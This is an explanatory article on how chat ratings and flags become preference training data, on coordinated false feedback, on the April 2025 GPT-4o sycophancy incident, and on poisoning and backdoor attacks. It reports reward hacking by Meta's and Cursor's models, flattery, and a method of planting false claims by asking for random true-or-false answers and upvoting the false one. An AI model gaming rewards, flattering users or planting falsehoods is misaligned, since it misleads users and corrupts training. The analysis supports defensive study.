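# Protecting user ratings and flags from coordinated abuse when they are used to train chat models

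## How a thumbs-up or a flag becomes training data

Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A click on either button is a rating. Many services also let users report a reply that breaks a rule or could do harm, usually through a short form. Such a report is a flag. Companies use ratings and flags, together called feedback, to see how a model is doing, and several also train later versions on it. Training on feedback gives users some influence over how the model behaves for everyone. People who deliberately send false feedback, alone or as a group with many accounts, get the same influence. How much damage they can do, and what a provider can do about it without losing honest users, depends first on what happens to feedback after users send it.

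A chat model is a large neural network that writes text piece by piece. Developers first train it to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then on examples of good answers, and finally on judgments about which replies are better. User feedback enters at this last stage, where each judgment is recorded in the training data as a preference label, which marks a reply as good or bad, or as better or worse than another.

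### From the click to the stored record

According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a signed-in user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and may then choose a reason, write a comment and attach the files used in the chat. The same button can therefore produce just a rating or, if the user selects "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason, something close to a flag.

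Under its *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a tool for developers, Google records the prompts and replies, any uploaded files, the rating, the chosen category, the comment, and details of which model wrote the reply and with what settings. Training doesn't use most of this. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study that planted false claims in a model through prompts and ratings alone, represents each record as a prompt, a reply and a rating.

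Providers usually keep more than the one rated reply. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account. This protects privacy, but someone who assembles a training set from these records cannot tell whether forty thumbs-downs came from forty people or from one unless an earlier step checked, and neither company describes such a step.

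Filtering is the least documented step in turning feedback into training data. Google sends feedback to "specially trained teams", and its reviewers also assess a subset of chats and write better replies, which the company uses to improve its models. When a rated chat is handled this way, the model is trained on the reviewer's correction instead of the user's rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives the fullest public account. It describes training a model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the team tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but the gain was marginal. They then did no major filtering, knowingly kept adversarial examples in the data, and relied on a separate safety score later in training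 to correct for them.

### What providers say they do with feedback

Rating a reply often overrides a user's earlier refusal to share data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating even when the user has opted out of training. X has the same rule for its chatbot Grok. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it, turning off the "Keep Activity" setting keeps a user's future chats out of model improvement until that user submits feedback. Google then collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the rating. An honest user who rates a reply about a medical worry therefore discloses private information, which an attacker using a scripted conversation does not have to do.

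Anthropic says it may use ratings for training, as well as for research and analysis of how well its services work. Its page for business customers says it does not train on their chats by default, except those that a user rates. The owner of a team account can switch off the rating buttons. OpenAI also does not train on business data by default, but API customers can opt in, for instance by giving feedback. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections" as an example of what the company's models can learn from. In Microsoft's Office applications, clicking a thumb opens a pane where users can describe what went well or badly, and administrators can turn feedback off.

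None of these companies promises to use ratings only for monitoring. Most say they "may" train on them, which reserves the right without confirming the practice. After a failed update in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had trained on ratings, and work by Han and colleagues confirms that Meta has too.

Flags can also help train models other than the chat model. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect violations of its rules, though it does not specify whether users or automatic systems raise these flags. Google uses feedback to detect and avoid unsafe requests. A false flag could therefore distort both a chat model and its safety filter.

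The policy pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and X omit the details that matter most for abuse: the number of ratings used, their weight in training, any limit on what one account can contribute and any test for coordinated feedback. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on openness, gave xAI, the maker of Grok, a score of zero for disclosing which usage data it trains on.

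### How few people click

Providers also rarely publish the response rate, the share of replies on which users give feedback. Among these providers, only Meta reports a measured figure, with about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages receiving a Love reaction. Users have to press and hold a message to leave one, so thumb buttons that are always visible may well get a higher rate, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't state a rate for theirs.

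Clicks don't come from a representative sample of users or topics. Love reactions (hearts) clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left them to close a conversation warmly. To train on such a sparse signal, Han and colleagues built a set of one million examples in which 10% of replies had a heart, and labelled every reply without one as a negative. Because so few users react, this rebalancing gave each heart a lot of weight. Judging from the share of hearts before and after, a reply with a heart was about 110 times as likely to enter the training set as a reply without one.

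### Three routes into the model

The oldest route goes through a reward model, a second network trained on preference labels to score replies. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, if r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

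Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs of a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards

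the highest average of r(x, y), minus β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. Developers set how much movement they tolerate with the constant β.

A rating does not quite fit this formula, which needs two replies, because it concerns only one. Meta instead trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a reply gets a heart, with the loss −log p when it does and −log(1 − p) when it does not. A heart at the end of a long chat may reflect the user's mood or an earlier reply more than the last one, so the classifier risks crediting the wrong reply. To measure how much accuracy is lost by training on single replies, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired replies, discarded one reply from each pair and trained a model on the rest. It ranked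 replies only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that best solves the reinforcement learning problem above gives each reply the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible replies to the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. Solving for the score, however, gives

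r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x),

and the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt no longer contains Z(x). Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss yields a formula for training the chat model directly:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ] − β log[ π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ] ).

The cancellation works only when both replies are to the same prompt, so a thumbs-up on one person's recipe can't be paired with a thumbs-down on another person's tax advice. DPO suits side-by-side votes, such as those in AI Studio, where Google shows two replies and records both along with the user's choice.

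Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, takes ratings as they come. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write h = log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] for how much more likely the model has become to give this reply, and z₀ for the model's overall drift from its starting point. The value of an example is then

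v = λ₊ σ( β(h − z₀) ) for a good reply, and v = λ₋ σ( β(z₀ − h) ) for a bad one,

and training minimises the average of λ − v, with the λ that belongs to the example. Raising the probability of good replies bluntly also raises z₀, so the model gains nothing by it and has to pick up what sets those replies apart. No second reply appears anywhere in the formula, which is why KTO fits a stored thumbs-up or thumbs-down more directly than the other two methods.

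KTO also works when good and bad examples are unbalanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO still beat DPO once they raised the weight on good examples, λ₊, to compensate. For one good example to every ten bad ones, they recommend a λ₊ of 10 to 15 and a λ₋ of 1. Each rating of the scarcer kind then counts ten to fifteen times as much as one of the other kind. This makes sense for honest data, but it also gives more influence to an attacker who sends the scarcer rating. In a separate test with one reply per prompt, as in real ratings, KTO won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers. DPO, with far more data, won 60.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the test is better evidence that KTO matches DPO than that it beats it.

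Contradictory marks are common in feedback, and DPO and KTO treat them differently. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A and 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, the condition that Ethayarajh and colleagues derive implies that the ideal DPO model still favours B if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A. The KTO update moves towards the majority's choice when good and bad marks carry equal weight. KTO also learns almost nothing from examples that are extremely surprising under the current model. Such examples are often mislabelled, so this helps against noise, but it can also leave a rare, correct complaint with almost no effect.

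### Ratings in live products

For Meta's live test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chat model without using KTO. They kept the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same in all three and changed only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
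|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the 28% increase amounts to some 280 extra hearts per million prompts, while helpfulness fell by 16%. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so the aggressive version began to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking, in one case turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score through a surface feature correlated with high scores. The reward model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

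The code editor Cursor uses programmers' responses to its suggestions as feedback, so it doesn't need rating buttons. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

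For Composer, Cursor's coding agent, the cycle from user feedback to an updated model takes about five hours, including automatic tests before release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. They also found reward hacking. The training pipeline at first discarded examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. Such a short cycle lets a team fix these faults quickly, but it leaves little time for a person to review the feedback before it changes the product.

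### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on ratings happened in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

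In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, different handling of memory, and an additional reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thought the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

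OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published neither the weight of the new signal nor an experiment that separates its effect from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much ratings contributed. Meta's three versions make the explanation more plausible, because they differed only in the weight on user approval, and helpfulness fell as that weight rose.

The checks before release failed to stop the update. OpenAI's standard test sets gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, so a model trained partly to earn approval was then tested partly on approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the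 favourable results, released the update, and later called that decision wrong.

Neither description of the incident mentions an attacker, fake accounts, a campaign or dishonest ratings. Most likely, ordinary people clicked thumbs-up on replies they enjoyed, and this helped to shift a model used by hundreds of millions. A group that wanted a particular shift could use the same kind of ratings to cause it. That shift might also go unnoticed for longer. The flattery showed up in all kinds of conversations and still took a weekend to confirm, while a change confined to one product or one politician would surface only when someone happened to ask about that subject.

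### The noise in honest feedback

Even without flattery, sincere feedback is an unreliable label because users sometimes praise behaviour that training should not reward. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what users write back to a chat model, such as "Great job!" or a request to label an axis, in two public collections of conversations. Unlike clicks, these written reactions are plentiful, making up more than half of user messages in the later turns of long conversations. But the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request, or encouraging it in the middle of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules.

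Researchers also tried to learn from complaints. They showed a stronger model each complaint, had it rewrite the reply that the user had complained about, and used the rewrites as training data. This helped on a test of short, human-designed questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that researchers underestimate the benefit of user feedback largely because of how they measure it. The researchers planted errors in 500 good replies, making four faulty versions of each, and asked models to improve the resulting 2,000 replies with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of repaired replies from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On 1,000 real complaints, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%,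 respectively. Yet a language model acting as judge often missed the improvement. In the real cases where only the reply written with feedback solved the problem, the judge preferred that reply 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The figures from real chats are shaky because the automatic measure of whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators there, but it agreed strongly on the planted errors.

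The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a complaint can be very good evidence of how to fix one reply for one person but poor evidence of what the model should do for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to separate these two kinds of evidence before they could run their experiment, and only 47.9% of the real complaints counted as applying to all users with the same question. In one that didn't, a user asked for a pasta recipe and afterwards said that it should be vegan. The reason is clear from the written complaint, but a bare thumbs-down would label a perfectly good recipe as bad in the training data, and nothing in the record would distinguish it from a malicious one.

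## False, mistaken and coordinated flags, and what protection would mean

A provider has good reason to treat a disappointed user and a saboteur differently, even when both leave the same thumbs-down. To do so, it has to judge separately whether the feedback is true and whether several accounts coordinated to send it.

### Truth and coordination

| | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| True | A user flags a reply that gives a dangerous drug dose | Members of a patients' group agree to look for wrong doses and flag those they find |
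| Untrue | A user marks a correct answer as wrong, by mistake or as a joke | A company pays people to mark correct answers about a rival's product as wrong |

A flag that misdescribes a reply is false if the sender knows it does, and mistaken if the sender believes the flag is right. Coordinated flags can be either. For example, an association whose members believe that vaccines cause autism could agree to mark correct answers about vaccines as wrong. The members wouldn't be lying, but their labels would be just as bad as deliberately false ones.

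Deliberate lies can do more damage than carelessness. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the users were honest, the model made errors on 4% of test messages. When half of them put the wrong label on 80% of their messages, it made errors on 31%. When that half labeled at random instead, to simulate laziness or honest error, the error rate was 16%. The gap is partly due to random labels being right half the time, while the deliberately false labelers were right only 20% of the time. Users who called everything safe, or everything unsafe, raised the error rate to 21% or 22% without having to read anything. The training sets held only about 200 messages, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates in a commercial chat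 model, but the ranking is plausible for larger systems too.

Coordination lets many users direct all their labels at one subject, whereas independent mistakes fall on many subjects and partly cancel out. It can also defeat the common safeguard of comparing each user with the crowd. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) points out that trolls can overwhelm this check if they agree among themselves and outnumber honest users. But the patients' group also directs many labels at one subject, so a provider can infer from coordination how much influence some feedback may have, not whether it is right.

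### Four hard cases

Suppose a new version of a chat model ends every reply with a question, and 5,000 fans of the old version agree on a forum to downvote it. If they downvote replies whose closing question annoys them, their ratings truthfully reflect their reactions. If they downvote everything in protest, including answers they found excellent, the ratings are false even though the fans' anger is sincere.

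Even if the fans' ratings are truthful, they distort the data. Suppose ordinary users rate one reply in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users left hearts, while the fans use the service equally often and rate every reply. The 5,000 fans then send as many ratings as five million ordinary users. The provider should keep these ratings but not treat them as a random sample.

A person who rates accurately from fifty accounts deceives the provider only about how many people sent the ratings. This hardly matters for a factual error, because one correct report of a wrong date is enough. It matters more on a question of taste, such as whether replies are too long, because the number of people who agree is most of the evidence. The provider should therefore treat the fifty accounts as one rater and keep what they reported. It should also be wary of them, since their owner could later use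 their good records to get false reports accepted.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, looks for this sort of deception in covert influence campaigns. According to its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, Meta removes operations in which people coordinate and use fake accounts to mislead others about who they are, and it judges behaviour rather than content. Applied to chat feedback, the same standard would catch the owner of the fifty accounts, even though the ratings were accurate, but not fans who each use their own account.

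A user may ask for help with something dangerous, get a proper refusal and click thumbs-down. The rating is accurate as a report of displeasure but wrong as a judgment that the model should have answered. Only the user knows whether it was a sincere opinion or an attempt to weaken the safety rules, but the provider doesn't need to know, because it should keep the label out of training either way. It can't discard every thumbs-down on a refusal, though, because models also refuse harmless requests and users are well placed to notice. A person or a reliable program has to check whether the refusal was proper.

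The most awkward case is a group that reports real errors, but only those that hurt its own political side. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors that are unfair to one party and 1,000 that are unfair to another. Ordinary users report 50 of each, and the group reports 500 more of those that hurt its party. If the provider corrects exactly the errors reported, 450 remain against the group's party and 950 against the other. Each correction makes the model more accurate, but it now makes more than twice as many unfair errors against one party as against the other. Discarding the group's reports would leave those 500 errors uncorrected. A better response is to have reviewers check a random sample of replies about both parties for unreported errors.

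Coordination itself is not a reason to discard feedback in any of these cases. A provider should want to exclude labels that misdescribe the reply, whatever the motive, and to stop extra accounts from inflating the count of people who gave feedback. Punishing a user requires evidence, beyond a wrong label, that the user lied about the reply or about who sent the feedback.

### Who looks at a flag, and who looks at a rating

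On most social media sites, a flag starts a review. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) explains that an employee or contractor usually examines the flagged post and removes or clears it. Unclear cases go to a policy team, which can keep a post no matter how many users flag it. For example, YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman whom military police shot during street protests in 2009. The video broke YouTube's rules on violence, but the company considered it newsworthy.

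Reviewers also make mistakes. Facebook once removed a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders* that showed two men kissing, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. It put the picture back and apologised only after a public controversy.

A rating may become a training label without anyone reviewing it. When Meta trained on heart reactions, no person judged whether the user had been right. Someone sending a false rating therefore only needs it to enter the dataset, while someone sending false flags has to fool a reviewer or send so many that reviewers stop reading carefully.

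Users can't always tell whether they are sending a rating or a flag. The companion chatbot Replika puts "Upvote", "Downvote", "Love", "Offensive", "Funny" and "Meaningless" in the same menu. Someone who taps "Offensive" may expect a person to read the message, but the help page says only that feedback helps the user's Replika learn.

Crawford and Gillespie call flags "a thin form of communication". Users can't use a flag to say how serious a problem is, dispute the rule itself, or mark something as troubling but worth keeping. The absence of a flag is even harder to interpret. People who saw a post and didn't flag it may have approved of it, been offended but doubted that flagging would help, or not known they could flag it. This is a strong objection to treating a missing reaction as a negative label, as Meta did with hearts, because approval, indifference and ignorance are then all recorded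 as disapproval of the reply.

### Organised flagging on social media

People have organised false or contested flags for almost as long as flags have existed. In 2007 a group of bloggers who objected to what they saw as pro-Muslim content on YouTube started "Operation Smackdown", which was still active in 2011. Crawford and Gillespie, drawing on research by Brittany Fiore-Silfvast, recount that the bloggers published step-by-step instructions for flagging videos as promoting terrorism, collected targets in playlists and announced a target of the day on Twitter. The bloggers celebrated when YouTube removed a video and attacked the company when it didn't. The campaign was coordinated, but its flags were not necessarily false, because many participants may have believed what they reported.

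In 2012 critics accused a conservative Facebook group called Truth4Time of organising flags against pro-gay groups. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because pro-gay activists were flagging its members' posts. Crawford and Gillespie conclude that one side or the other seems to have organised flagging, but outsiders couldn't establish which. A year later Twitter introduced a flag for individual tweets after a campaigner received rape threats. Within weeks white supremacists were using it to shut down feminists' accounts.

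The clearest evidence of deliberately false reports comes from Vietnam. In December 2021, Meta removed a network that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government (Meta, 2021). The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts and sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* reports that members made their complaints more convincing by copying a target's account and using the copy to report the real one as an impostor. The Vietnamese government responded that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements.

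Five months earlier, Meta had removed a separate Vietnamese group called E47, whose members reported posts they disliked to get them taken down, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. In 2022 it removed a mass-reporting network in Indonesia and, in India, a network for brigading, in which people gang up on a target with comments or posts, according to Meta (2022). Meta's *Security* page counts more than 200 networks since 2017, but that includes covert influence operations and cyber espionage, so it doesn't measure how common mass reporting is.

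Meta's rule against mass reporting forbids people to work together to report an account or post "to get it incorrectly taken down". Unlike Meta's rule against fake identities, it depends on whether the intended result is wrong. It therefore covers real people with real accounts, which the Vietnamese network partly used, and allows a group to report genuine violations. A chat provider could copy the rule almost word for word. But Meta's reviewers can compare a report with the post and the rule, whereas a thumbs-down with no reason attached contains no specific claim to check.

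### Campaigns by users of chatbots

There is no well-documented campaign by chatbot users to steer a model through ratings. Users have organised, but in the known campaigns they publicly addressed the company rather than trying to influence its training data.

The largest of these protests began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Users who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice turned personal grievances into a protest about rights.

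In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until March 2026, the month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. About 11% of the posts clear enough to classify concerned collective action, which Wu describes as petitions, community action and efforts to keep the issue visible. Wu does not list organised rating among the tactics. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI said it considered feedback from GPT-4o's supporters when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

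These posts also illustrate that volume is a poor measure of support. Lai's came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, almost ten posts each, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers can count the accounts behind posts on a public site, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the accounts behind thumbs-downs.

Replika's users had a more direct way to influence its model. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) note in *AI-induced sexual harassment* that the company's chief executive said it had fine-tuned its 2021 model on user feedback. They found 800 reviews in Google's app store in which users complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot, often after they had told it to stop. Ratings from users who enjoyed sexual messages may have helped produce this behaviour, but app reviews can't establish that, and they are not ratings of individual replies.

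On Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, users mostly try to shape a character of their own. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes users who supply sample dialogue, write carefully, hoping the bot will imitate them, and edit its replies. When the company replaced several popular models, discontented users complained publicly, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

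*User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to steering by ratings. Nine of its 20 interviewees, all experienced users of AI companions, had given one star or clicked "dislike" to correct discriminatory replies. One interviewee thought that several low ratings could succeed where a single one would not, and another expected "good users" to improve the bot for everybody. They had a motive for a campaign, and users of such apps already exchange tips on Reddit and Chinese social media, but the paper doesn't report an organised one. The interviewees had all posted about correcting a bot, so nine out of 20 doesn't show how common such ratings are among users in general.

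Hostile users have tried to corrupt chatbots through conversation rather than ratings. Microsoft's Tay, for example, began to produce racist messages soon after people on Twitter started talking to it. When Ju and colleagues examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, paid annotators judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. So about one message in eight was rude or inappropriate, which makes malicious ratings likely wherever a chatbot has a rating button, but doesn't show that anyone coordinates them. The lack of documented campaigns is weak evidence that none exist, because only the provider can see the ratings.

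### Organised feedback as collective action

A body of research defends the organised use of data as a legitimate way to influence models. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, define algorithmic collective action as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model. They see it as a complement to regulation and to the company's own design choices. The argument has force for chat models because the company alone decides what to train on, individual users have almost no influence, and the few who rate or flag responses are not a representative sample. An organised group may speak for people missing from the existing data.

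In the standard example, from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), fans promote songs by agreeing on where to place them in their playlists. The playlists are authentic, participants can still enjoy them, and recommendations for other listeners stay largely the same. The paper contrasts this strategy with typical attacks that poison training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents such behaviour as a way for users to regain some control over the data that platforms use.

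Other strategies in this literature depend on untrue ratings. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who jointly rate an item higher than they otherwise would so that a recommender shows it more often. It also derives conditions under which the platform gains engagement. These ratings are false flags by the definitions used here, even if the motive is generous and the platform benefits.

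That defence is weaker for a chat model. An inflated rating for a song changes only how often listeners hear it, but an inflated rating for a reply trains the model to write more replies like it. If English speakers upvoted every answer in Welsh to encourage better service for Welsh speakers, they would reward bad Welsh along with good. The effects also reach people who never joined the campaign and can't see what happened. When several groups act at the same time, a situation Battiloro and colleagues study, the outcome depends on each group's size and strategy. They tested their theory on classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data, so their results don't measure what rival groups could do to a chat model.

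Organised users have a reasonable claim to be heard, but that doesn't oblige a provider to treat their ratings as labels. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another channel, a survey in which members of the public voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. People who vote in such a survey openly state what the model should do for everyone. Fans of an old model could use a channel like this to ask for it back without marking good answers as bad.

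### Three senses of protection

A provider that promises to protect its feedback could mean any of three things, which can be called immunity, deterrence and recovery.

Immunity means that false flags cannot change the model. If M(D) is the model that results from training on honest feedback D, and F is any set of false flags, then

M(D + F) = M(D).

If an honest thumbs-down and a false one leave identical records, any training method that learns from the first also learns from the second. A provider can therefore be fully immune to abuse only if it checks every label or ignores the ones it can't check. Even if it uses ratings only to choose which replies its reviewers examine, a group that reports only one side's faults still decides where the reviewers look. A more realistic aim is to ensure that k dishonest accounts can shift the model's behaviour by at most some small amount.

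Deterrence means that changing the model costs more than it is worth. Suppose an attacker needs n false labels to enter the training data, each submission costs c, and a share q of submissions gets past the provider's filters. The attack doesn't pay if

n × c / q > V,

where V is the value of the change to the attacker. With 1,000 labels needed, a cost of 20 cents each and half of them getting through, the price is $400. If only a tenth get through, it rises to $2,000. That would stop most pranksters, but perhaps not a company that hopes to take customers from a rival, and hardly a government with critics to silence.

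Accounts may also be cheap for attackers. Meta (2026) reports about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that people in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to keep until they were old enough to be useful. If a provider raises c by making the form longer, it raises c for honest users too. Honest users may give up first, because they gain almost nothing personally from improving a future model, while an attacker may gain a great deal from each successful label.

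Recovery means the provider notices a harmful change and reverses it before it reaches users. By this standard OpenAI failed in April 2025, because it discovered GPT-4o's flattery only after release, although the rollback limited the harm. OpenAI later said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That might make flattery less rewarding in training, but recovery also requires a test that covers the changed behaviour, a saved copy of the earlier model and a record of which feedback went into each version. Without that record, the provider has to undo the whole update, including its improvements.

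To recover from harmful feedback, the provider only has to notice that the model has become worse, whatever the users' motives were. The same checks can therefore catch damage from users who lie, users who make mistakes, and a crowd of sincere users who like flattery. An attacker can still get past these checks by choosing a subject that no test covers.

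## Why a small number of planted labels can change a model

An attacker who picks a subject that no test covers still has to move the model, and many researchers have assumed that ratings give an ordinary user too little power to do that. As Hillel and colleagues describe it, the usual case for treating user feedback as low-risk rests on claims that can be set out as four premises:

1. Honest users far outnumber attackers.
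2. A label's influence is proportional to its share of the training data, so honest labels dilute false ones.
3. Users can't write the replies they rate, so they can only reward what the model already says.
4. Preference training alters a model's tone, style and safety habits, but not its knowledge.

Honest users outnumber attackers on any large chat service, but the other premises are only partly true. An attacker would choose a narrow subject that few honest users rate, where there are too few honest labels to dilute the planted ones.

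### Getting a false answer to reward

In most early research on poisoned preference data, the attacker could write training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes several such attacks. Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted the data for a reward model so that a secret phrase would make the chat model comply with harmful requests. Researchers call such a hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour a backdoor. Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 planted examples to give chosen words a negative slant, though their examples were written answers rather than ratings. Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of attacks on preference data, including data for DPO, and found the attacks feasible. Hillel and colleagues object that this work mostly changed style or installed backdoors, and typically assumed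 an attacker who controls both the prompt and the reply. This assumption fits a corrupt contractor better than a chat user.

In their own attack, the user can only send prompts and rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and clicks thumbs-up when the false one appears. This lets the user supply the content of the reply even though the model writes it, as the rules of the service require.

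The random choice matters because of how preference training works. A user can rate a false answer only if the model gives it, and training has little left to teach if the model gives it every time. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability p. An attempt produces something to reward with probability p, and the reward then pushes the model towards the false answer with a force proportional to 1 − p. On average, each attempt therefore achieves

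p × (1 − p),

which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. For an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, it is 0.0099, about 25 times less.

Models often comply with such requests. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and the two open models that Hillel and colleagues used for training, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it in 47% and 68%. Nobody trained GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so its result shows only that a strong model will produce the false answer. Each prompt contains both answers, which is unusual, so a provider that reads the prompts can look for that pattern.

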